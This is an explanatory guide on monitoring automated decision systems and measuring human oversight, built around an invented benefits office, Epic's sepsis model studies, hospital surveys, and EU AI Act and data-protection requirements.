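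1. Take the average over a few months when the office has reason to think the system was working. For precision, this is 14%.
2. Work out how far a weekly figure strays from the average by chance. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which for a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 263 checked flags a week, it is 2.1 percentage points.
3. Draw lines three standard deviations above and below the average, here at about 7.6% and 20.5%.
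4. Plot each week's figure, and look for a cause when one falls outside the lines.

A figure falls outside such lines by chance about once every 370 weeks, or seven years. An office with six charts would see a false alarm roughly every 14 months, which is tolerable.

Detection is slower as a result. After sensitivity halves, the weekly precision has about an even chance of falling below the lower line, so the chart takes two weeks on average to give a signal. The office can speed this up by also counting two weeks out of three beyond two standard deviations as a signal. This raises the chance of detection within two weeks from about 76% to 90%, but causes somewhat more false alarms.

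The chart for flag volume is much worse at revealing the decline. The system normally flags 11.4% of claims, and the chart's lines are at 9.4% and 13.4%. After the decline it flags 10.6%, which is still between the lines, so the supervisor could watch the chart for months without seeing anything wrong.

### Checking claims that nobody flagged

The most direct way to estimate how many irregular claims the system misses is to review a random sample of unflagged claims, but the evidence accumulates slowly. A sample of 300 would contain an average of 1.4 irregular claims before the decline and four after it. Reviewing the sample takes 100 hours, twice as long as reviewing 150 flags.

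An analyst who reviews 100 claims a month will find two missed claims in about 24% of samples when the system is working normally and in 14% when its sensitivity has halved, so finding two hardly helps the office tell which is true. If the analyst finds one, the actual number of missed claims could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 160 a month. If the office treats four or more as an alarm, the false alarm rate is about 5%, but the office detects the decline only 57% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the office would have to review roughly 600 claims, which would take six months.

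The office still needs the sample, because precision can hold steady when the system misses more irregular claims and fall when it misses fewer. Suppose 80 false claims of a new kind start arriving each month, and the system flags none of them. Precision stays at 14% and the number of flags hardly changes, but the office now misses 120 irregular claims instead of 40. Now suppose instead that a clearer claim form halves the number of irregular claims. The system flags 80 irregular claims and 990 sound ones, so precision falls to 7.5%, as if the system had broken, but the office misses only 20 irregular claims instead of 40.

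When precision drops, the analyst should therefore investigate. The easiest first step is to rerun a reference set, a fixed collection of old claims with known answers that the provider never used for training. If the set contains 200 irregular claims and the system normally flags 160 of them but now flags only 80, something in the software has changed. If it still flags 160, the software is probably intact, and either the claims or the incoming data have changed. The analyst can then review extra unflagged claims to see whether the system is missing more irregular claims or there are fewer to find.

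### What drift tests detect

Many monitoring products detect possible problems without using the right answers, by comparing recent data with older data and giving an alert when the two differ. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) distinguish between data drift, where the inputs move away from those the model learned from, and concept drift, where the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. They note that organisations use changes in inputs and predictions as stand-ins for accuracy because the right answers are often unavailable while the system is running.

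One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares two sets of numbers, such as the incomes that claimants declared last spring and this month. At each income level, it compares the share of claimants below that level in the two periods, then finds the largest gap. If 50% of claimants declared under £1,000 last spring and 42% do now, and no other gap is larger, the result is eight percentage points. The test then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

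With enough data, such tests detect changes too small to matter. If the office compares two months of 10,000 claims each, a rise in the share of app-based workers from 10% to 11% is statistically significant. And if software tests many inputs, some will fail by chance. At a 5% false alarm rate, a model with 20 inputs would produce about one false alarm per round of testing, and Rotterdam's fraud model, with its 315 inputs, would have produced about 16.

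Even a large, genuine change in inputs doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. If rents rose every April, a test would detect the change, but the system might still catch the same share of irregular claims. It is more dangerous when decisions get worse without any change in the inputs. For example, if the office changed its rules to count wages in the month they arrive, the woman with two paydays in October would have an irregular claim, even though its figures were the same. No test of the inputs could detect this, but someone who knows the rules could predict it.

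The arrival of Covid-19 shows how hard it is to interpret a real shift. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tracked alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of possible sepsis. For nine weeks, the model flagged 9% or 10% of patients a day. Over the next four weeks, the share rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and then 23%. Three weeks after the first Covid case, there were 43% more alerts than three weeks before it, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

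The University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. A simple chart of alert volume would have revealed the increase within a week or two. But the study did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may not have become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The increase was a good reason to investigate and to relieve the nurses, but it was not enough to establish whether the model had failed.

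A small office should run drift tests on the few inputs that matter most and use the results to decide what to investigate. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work on such systems. Seventy per cent had encountered problems in live use, most often with the model's performance. Even these specialists complained that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring caused alert fatigue.

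Buyers should also ask for evidence that a monitoring product works. In their 2026 review, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues found that 45 of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool included no formal evaluation of it, and only nine tested it on a live system.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

It can take weeks to learn whether a flag was right, and the easy cases tend to be settled first. A caseworker can clear a flag caused by an early payday in 20 minutes, but a claimant may contest an upheld flag for a month. Suppose that after one week the office has settled 70% of its wrong flags and only 30% of its right ones. Precision among the settled flags is 6.5%, which looks like a sharp drop even though the system's performance has not changed.

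The office can avoid this by assigning each outcome to the week in which the system scored the claim, and comparing weeks after the same amount of time has passed since each. If nearly all disputes end within six weeks, this week's report should give the precision for flags from six weeks ago. That delays detection by six weeks, so the figures on volume and inputs, which are available sooner, are still worth reporting alongside it.

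Other outcomes remain unknown because nobody checks them. If the office investigates only flagged claims, its records will contain only the irregular claims that the system caught, and the system's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Retraining on those records can worsen the problem by training the model to treat unflagged claims as sound. The random sample gives the provider at least some examples of irregular claims that the system misses.

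Alerts can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge them. In hospital studies, researchers often identify sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Similarly, if caseworkers tend to uphold high scores, their decisions could make the scores look more accurate than they are.

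### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company had developed and tested it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

The outside evaluation described earlier, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It also measured how often a patient with sepsis scored higher than a patient without it. This figure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect model. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially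 worse than Epic had reported, and it gave alerts for 18% of all patients.

A more useful figure for a hospital is the number of sepsis patients the model identified who had not received timely antibiotics, because an alert had the best chance of helping them. There were only 183 such patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and of little clinical use. A benefits office could have the same argument with its provider if one counts every overpayment as irregular and the other counts only proven fraud.

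Hospitals elsewhere learned of the problem largely because one hospital using the model had researchers who could test it and publish the result. The work took time, and the Michigan patients it covered had been in hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Nurses had complained in 2020 about the number of alerts, not about missed cases.

Later studies showed that Michigan's result could not be assumed to hold at other hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Another Michigan study, of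 77,000 patients, raised the possibility that the model was partly copying doctors. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) explains that some of the model's information came from treatments that clinicians order once they suspect sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

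| Health system | AUC | Threshold score that catches 60% | Precision at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one everywhere. On the same patients, the old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision between 7% and 14%. But the thresholds differ so much between hospitals that none can safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

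The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour. The researchers excluded them because the model gives no reliable score in that hour if a blood count is not yet available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases in time.

The study began after the hospitals had switched to the new version, so the new version's alerts could have influenced the orders used to define sepsis and made the system look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change and the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts. The study did not examine whether the new version saved lives.

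To avoid the influence of alerts, Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the second version without showing clinicians the scores, which the software calculated every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. They found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases under the three definitions, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. They also calculated performance for each week and detected no drift over nearly six months.

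A benefits office could copy this method on a small scale by letting a new system score claims for a month while caseworkers continue as before, then comparing the scores with the caseworkers' findings. It should write down its definition of an irregular claim first, since changing the definition later can look like drift.

According to figures that Epic gave Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations were using the improved second version in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the first and so were not benefiting from the improvements.

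### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals report that they check their predictive systems, but many do not check all of them. The best figures come from a 2024 survey that Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The table covers hospitals that used predictive systems.

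| Type of check | Any models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The person who knew most about each hospital's information technology was supposed to complete the survey. Yet 18% of respondents did not know whether anyone was monitoring the systems, so the results of any monitoring at their hospitals were probably not reaching the people who would have to act on them. Hospitals also decided for themselves what counted as an evaluation, so a yearly look at the vendor's figures could count as much as a test like Michigan's. About half of the hospitals responded, and those that take monitoring seriously may have been more likely to do so.

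Three-quarters of the hospitals made more than one group responsible for evaluation. This brings in expertise, but as with other shared tasks, there is a risk that nobody does it.

Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test accuracy and bias locally. They are also the least likely to have researchers who could do what Michigan's did. Use of AI is spreading. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 70% used it to predict risks to inpatients. Of the hospitals with predictive systems, 74% got at least some of them from the company that supplied their health-record system, so that company's notices and test results matter a great deal.

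### What accreditors and regulators ask

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on using AI responsibly. The law firm Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* describes it as a high-level framework to help hospitals deploy, govern and monitor AI tools. A commentary, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), predicts that compliance will require monitoring dashboards, incident reporting and documentation. It also predicts substantial new investment, although hospitals already have similar arrangements for patient safety.

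The Joint Commission followed this with a certificate in 2026. It is voluntary, and monitoring is one of its five areas, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certificate covers a hospital's procedures and does not validate any product. A hospital with a sound monitoring process could therefore be certified while using a poor sepsis model, at least until monitoring revealed the problem.

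Regulators are still working out how to measure performance in ordinary use. In November 2026, ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety, announced a contract from the Food and Drug Administration to help develop a way to do this for AI-enabled devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part but has given no timetable. ECRI has also opened its network for reporting device problems to reports about AI.

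ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, wants hospitals to decide, before they buy a device, how they will detect failures and who may take it out of use. He also doubts that a clinician's glance at an X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often such reviews catch serious errors. These are sensible requirements for any organization that deploys an automated system, and a benefits office can adopt them without waiting for a regulator.

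### What to demand from the provider

A small organisation can't evaluate 38,455 cases, but before signing a contract it can insist on what it needs for simpler checks.

- **Notice of updates.** The provider gives 30 days' written notice of any change to the model, its inputs or its threshold, and same-day notice of emergency repairs. The notice describes the change in plain words and compares the old and new versions on the same past cases.
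- **A way back.** The office can refuse or postpone an update, or return to the previous version, until it has rerun its reference set.
- **Complete records.** The office can export the score, inputs, date and software version for every claim, including unflagged ones. Without these it cannot draw a random sample or reopen past decisions.
- **Test results with definitions.** The provider states what it counted as an irregular claim, whose records it used, how old they were, and how results differed by group. Schabacker compares this kind of disclosure to a nutrition label.
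- **Local settings.** The provider helps the office run the system silently and choose a threshold from its own results.
- **News from other customers.** If another office discovers a fault, the provider tells everyone who uses the same version. Had a vendor promised this in 2020, a complaint from one hospital's nurses could have prompted checks at others.
- **Contact details for somebody who can investigate**, with a deadline for a first answer.

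None of these demands requires providers to reveal how a model works, which they may refuse to do because it is a trade secret. They may have a better objection to keeping old versions running, which costs money and can leave security holes open. Running them for a fixed period, such as 60 days, is a reasonable compromise.

Small offices that use the same product can also share the work. Ten offices that each review 60 unflagged claims together have the 600 that one office would need half a year to collect. The combined sample would reveal a fault in the shared software, but not a fault that affects only one office's data.

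### A weekly report on one page

The supervisor of the invented office could read the following page in a few minutes. In this example, payroll data is normally missing or implausible in 2% of claims, and caseworkers clear 80% of flags. The analyst prepares the page and recalculates its ranges if the number of claims changes much.

| Figure | Usual range | Action if it falls outside |
|---|---|---|
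| Share of claims flagged | 9.4% to 13.4% | The analyst checks the inputs and any software changes the same day |
| Payroll data missing or implausible | Up to 2.9% | A caseworker or the analyst pauses flags that depend on the payroll feed, and the analyst contacts its supplier |
| Precision of flags from six weeks ago, all checked | 7.6% to 20.5% | The analyst reruns the reference set, then reviews extra unflagged claims. If the system is missing more, the manager decides whether to lower the threshold or suspend it |
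| Share of flags that caseworkers clear | 73% to 88% | The supervisor compares it with precision for the same weeks. If precision is steady, the supervisor reads a sample of decisions with the caseworkers |
| Wrong flags per 100 sound claims in each group, over three months | No group above 13, against an average of 10 | The compliance officer investigates, and caseworkers give that group's flags a second review in the meantime |
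| Irregular claims in the latest 300 sampled from unflagged ones | 0 to 3 | The analyst reviews another 300 over the next month and looks for a common feature in the missed claims |
| Software version | Same as last week | The analyst reruns the reference set. If the provider gave no notice, the manager complains and asks for the old version back |

The limit for groups is a policy choice rather than a calculation. When a group is small, the analyst should check whether chance could explain the difference.

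Figures that change together often point to the cause. If flags and missing inputs both jump on the same day, the payroll feed has probably failed. If precision falls in the week after an update, the update is the likely cause. The hardest case is a slow decline in precision while the other figures look normal, because the supervisor will be tempted to wait for another week's figures. The office should agree in advance that low precision in two weeks out of three is enough to start the investigation.

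## Testing whether the oversight works and meets the law

A supervisor can learn from a weekly report that the system has changed, but not whether the caseworkers' reviews improve decisions. An auditor, a regulator or the office's director may have to judge that. To judge whether the reviews also meet the law, they need to know what the law counts as human involvement.

### What to measure

The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that operators correct. The wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that they replace with a wrong decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

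An assessor needs to measure both how often operators override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones, because an operator can get a perfect score on the first by overriding everything and on the second by overriding nothing.

The assessor also needs to know how often caseworkers are right without the system, how often they are right with it, and how often the system is right alone. The office can measure this on closed claims whose correct answers it has established. Half of the caseworkers decide set A without the system and set B with it, and the other half decide set A with it and set B without it, so nobody sees the same claim twice. The office also scores the system alone on both sets.

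### A thousand decisions

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. An operator reviews all 1,000, catches 70% of the wrong decisions and overrides 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Overridden | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Errors after review | 15 | 95 | 110 |

The operator caught most of the system's mistakes but also overrode many correct outputs, so the number of errors rose from 50 to 110. A test that used only wrong outputs would have missed these new errors and rated the operator highly.

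To find the point at which review stops helping, let e be the system's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrongful override rate. For each decision, review removes c × e errors on average and adds w × (1 − e). The two are equal when

w = c × e / (1 − e)

Here the break-even rate is 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 3.7%, which means 35 wrongful overrides among the 950 correct outputs. If the operator makes more than 35, the office would make fewer mistakes by always following the system. At exactly 35, the reviews don't reduce the total number of mistakes, and 1,000 reviews at £12 each have cost the office £12,000.

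The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, where overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer. With more than two possible answers, a wrong output counts as caught only if the operator replaces it with the right answer.

| System's error rate | Break-even wrongful override rate, if operators catch 70% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 17.5% |
| 5% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.7% |

The better the system, the more careful operators have to be about overriding it.

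The invented benefits office is at the other end of the table, because 71% of its flags are wrong at the stricter threshold. It would make 294 mistakes a month if it upheld all 414 flags, and 120 if it cleared them all. Caseworkers reviewing the flags make 53, given the error rates assumed earlier. Their review improves decisions on flagged claims, but it doesn't catch the 80 irregular claims that the system misses.

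### When one mistake is worse than another

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. If leaving a wrong output in place does M units of harm and a wrongful override does W, review is worthwhile when

c × e × M > w × (1 − e) × W

For the 1,000 decisions, that means 35M must be greater than 95W, so an uncorrected output must do more than 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful override. This could easily be true in a hospital, where a mistake by the system might be a missed case of sepsis and a wrongful override might mean an unnecessary blood test. The hospital would then be better off with 110 errors than with 50.

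Unequal harms can also weaken the case for review. If the system's mistakes are small overpayments and a wrongful override stops somebody's rent money, the override might do twice as much harm as a system mistake. The break-even rate would then fall from 3.7% to 1.8%. The deployer should decide how to weight these harms before seeing the test results, because it could justify almost any result by choosing the weights afterwards.

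### Why the override rate proves little

Operators with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and two operators each override 35, a rate of 3.5%. One overrides only wrong outputs, leaving 15 errors. The other picks at random, correcting about two wrong outputs and making about 33 correct ones wrong, which leaves about 81 errors.

A rate of zero is ideal if the system made no mistakes, but if it made 50, the operator caught none of them. The 95% agreement rate in Spain's VioGén system therefore could not show whether police officers were careless. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the system, and point out that this doesn't measure whether people were right to agree. They make a similar point about questionnaires on trust and confidence.

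Someone has to re-examine the cases to learn whether overrides are justified. Wrongful overrides are fairly easy to find, because all 95 are among the 130 overridden outputs. The 15 missed errors are harder to find because they are scattered among 870 accepted outputs, or about one in 58. Seeded errors are therefore most useful for measuring the catch rate.

### How much a seeded test can tell

If operators catch 28 of 40 seeded errors, their catch rate in the test is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 82%. For a system with a 5% error rate, the break-even wrongful override rate is then between 2.9% and 4.3%.

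Under the schedule described earlier, the six caseworkers together receive 12 wrong seeded flags a month, so reaching 40 takes more than three months. A single caseworker would need 20 months. Narrowing the range to about five points either side of 70% would take roughly 320 seeded errors, or more than two years for all six. The office can use these results to judge the arrangement as a whole, but it would be unfair to rank individual caseworkers on them.

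An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose half of the 40 errors involved early paydays and caseworkers caught 19 of those, while the other half involved missing income records and they caught nine. The overall rate is still 70%, but caseworkers missed more than half of the income-record errors. The test also doesn't measure how well they catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

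### Finding out why operators miss errors

If operators write down their own answer before seeing the system's, an assessor can tell which of the system's errors they never noticed and which they noticed but accepted. Suppose the operator in the example would have been right on 880 of the 1,000 decisions without help.

| Operator's first answer | System's output | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
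| Right | Right | 840 | 840 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this, and Raees and Papangelis found them in about half of the studies. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the system contradicts it, here 35 of 40 times, or 88%. Relative AI reliance is how often people change a wrong answer when the system is right, here 15 of 110 times, or 14%.

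This operator seldom gives in to a wrong output but rarely accepts a correction, so more training about automation bias would probably make matters worse. The operator still errs on 15 of the system's wrong outputs and would have got ten of those cases wrong alone, so better evidence on the screen might help more than a warning.

Twenty of the 22 studies included a step in which people answered before seeing the advice. Answering first can change how people behave, as it seems to have done in the heart-sound trial, so the office should use this method in occasional tests and not assume that the results describe ordinary work. The office also has no published benchmark to compare itself with, since 20 of the studies relied on novices.

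### Do people and systems do better together?

In the example, the person alone makes 120 errors, the system alone makes 50, and the two together make 110. Using the system's help, the person makes 10 fewer errors, but that is still 60 more than the system makes alone.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and occurred mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

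The experiments came out between 2020 and 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's. Later results are mixed. The car buyers did worse than the model that advised them, and the physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but the students who read a language model's reasons for its answers to logic questions did better than the model. A benefits office can't predict from these results how its own caseworkers will do.

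Another argument for keeping operators who make ordinary results slightly worse is that they protect against a breakdown. Suppose a fault makes the system wrong on 500 of 1,000 decisions. If the operator's two rates stay the same, review cuts the errors by 300, to 200. In a normal month, review adds 60 errors. It therefore reduces total errors only if such a fault affects more than one month in six, and the operator's catch rate might fall during a breakdown. An automatic check on the incoming data, with a person who can stop the system, would probably give most of the same protection at a lower cost.

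### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not set a minimum catch rate. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and some built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 14 is about design. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

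- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Enabling somebody to remain aware of automation bias is a modest requirement, and a provider might try to meet it with a general warning. Such warnings had inconsistent effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

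For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26 covers deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also:

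- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
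- tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists with decisions about them
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, if the deployer is their employer.

Six months of logs may not be enough to reopen old decisions. The benefits office would need about that long just to review the 600 unflagged claims it needs to detect a large rise in missed cases. It should keep its records longer if data-protection law allows.

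The article also forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on facial recognition or another biometric match from recorded material. As in Jacksonville Beach, much would depend on whether a photo lineup counts as an additional basis for the decision.

Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire for this assessment and invited comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

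### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. The law firm Cobalt gives the original dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
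| Products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A public benefits office in the EU that already uses a flagging system could have until 2030, while a company with an old hiring tool might never have to comply if the design stays the same. Cobalt points out that the regulation doesn't specify exactly which changes count as significant, so a deployer should ask its provider how it classifies each update.

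The AI literacy duty, which already applies, has become weaker. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended article, they must take measures to support its development but needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual.

Deployers also lack detailed standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, which covers quality management. A system that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Until a harmonised standard for human oversight appears, a deployer's own test results are likely to be among its better evidence of compliance.

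### A human reviewer does not remove high-risk status

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a person. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose.

One of the guidelines' examples is almost identical to the invented benefits office. In it, a system checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for a human case handler to investigate. The Commission considers the system high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

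The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, provided they don't profile people. In the draft's examples, software that translates applications is exempt, and so is a chatbot that gives a case handler an applicant's age. A chatbot that answers legal questions about whether a particular applicant is eligible is not exempt, even if the case handler makes the decision. What the reviewer does can help show that a task is preparatory, but a provider cannot get the exemption just by requiring a review.

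The Commission published the guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for consultation. They don't bind courts, but a provider that ignored such a close example would take a considerable risk.

### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Under data-protection law, the test is whether a person really took part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, with safeguards that normally include the right to have a person intervene. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so deployers should check the current text.

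A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person reviews it later. In its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Other authorities define the necessary involvement differently.

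| Rules | Who must follow them | What they say about human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public and private organisations | A decision is solely automated if no person has meaningful involvement in taking it. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far it relies on profiling |
| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
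| US Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025 | Federal agencies | Extra safeguards apply when an output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. They include suitable human oversight and trained operators |

California's test is the easiest to check. An assessor can ask reviewers to interpret sample outputs, look in the logs to see whether they opened anything besides the output, and find out whether their changes took effect. Businesses that already use automated decision systems for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The regulations don't cover public benefits offices.

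The federal test leaves more room for argument, because an agency can say that its reviewer, not the software, supplied the principal basis for a decision. Froude criticizes the Department of Homeland Security for this kind of reasoning. The same argument would not change a system's classification under the EU's draft guidelines.

If a flag in the invented office stops a payment until a caseworker reviews the flag, no person took part in the decision to stop the payment, however careful the later review is. A regulator might reasonably treat the delay as an automated decision in its own right, especially if it causes someone to miss a rent payment. The office could avoid this problem by having a caseworker read the flag before any payment stops.

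All these tests concern a person's role more than the person's results. The operator who raised errors from 50 to 110 could still meet every Californian condition. An office therefore has to test separately whether its oversight is lawful and whether it works.

### Evidence and paperwork

According to a commentary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document oversight under Article 26 often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but an assessor should ask for records of what those people did.

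| Legal requirement | Weak proof | Better proof |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | Course certificates | Catch rates and wrongful override rates on cases with known answers |
| Authority to change a decision | A job description | Logs showing that overrides took effect and that managers did not routinely reverse them |
| Necessary support | A staffing plan | Hours available and hours needed for each month's flags |
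| Ability to stop the system | A page in the manual | The date of the last drill, who stopped the system and how long it took |
| Review of other relevant information | A policy telling staff to consider it | Logs showing which records reviewers opened before deciding |

Even the better proof has limits. A log can show that a caseworker opened a payslip, but not that they read it.

The EDPS's May 2026 checklist contains both sorts of item. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not designed as a formal compliance test. The table sorts the checklist's items by whether carrying them out would produce any evidence of how well oversight works.

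| Heading in the checklist | Items that produce evidence | Items that produce only paperwork, or a safeguard nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | None | Documented roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures |
| User training | Exercises based on known failures, if someone scores them | Initial training, and teaching on ethics and automation bias |
| Accountability | Analysis of the root cause after a failure | Decision logs that nobody analyses, written lessons, and a review of the oversight procedure after each update |
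| Engagement | Error detection rate, and the measured effect of oversight on decisions | Override frequency alone, reports to management, and refresher training for managers |
| Explainability | A check that staff can trace decisions to their grounds | Plain-language summaries and confidence scores on the screen |
| Four-eyes principle | Rates of agreement between operators who judge independently | A requirement for two reviewers, and a procedure for settling disputes |
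| Feedback | Results of appeals | The existence of an appeal route, and a plan to use feedback in retraining |
| Expertise | None | A list of the skills each role needs |
| Critical awareness | Tests of operators working without the system | Rotation between tasks |
| Authorisation | None, unless staff practise stopping the system | Written duties, a stated power to override, and a formal power to stop the system without reprisal |
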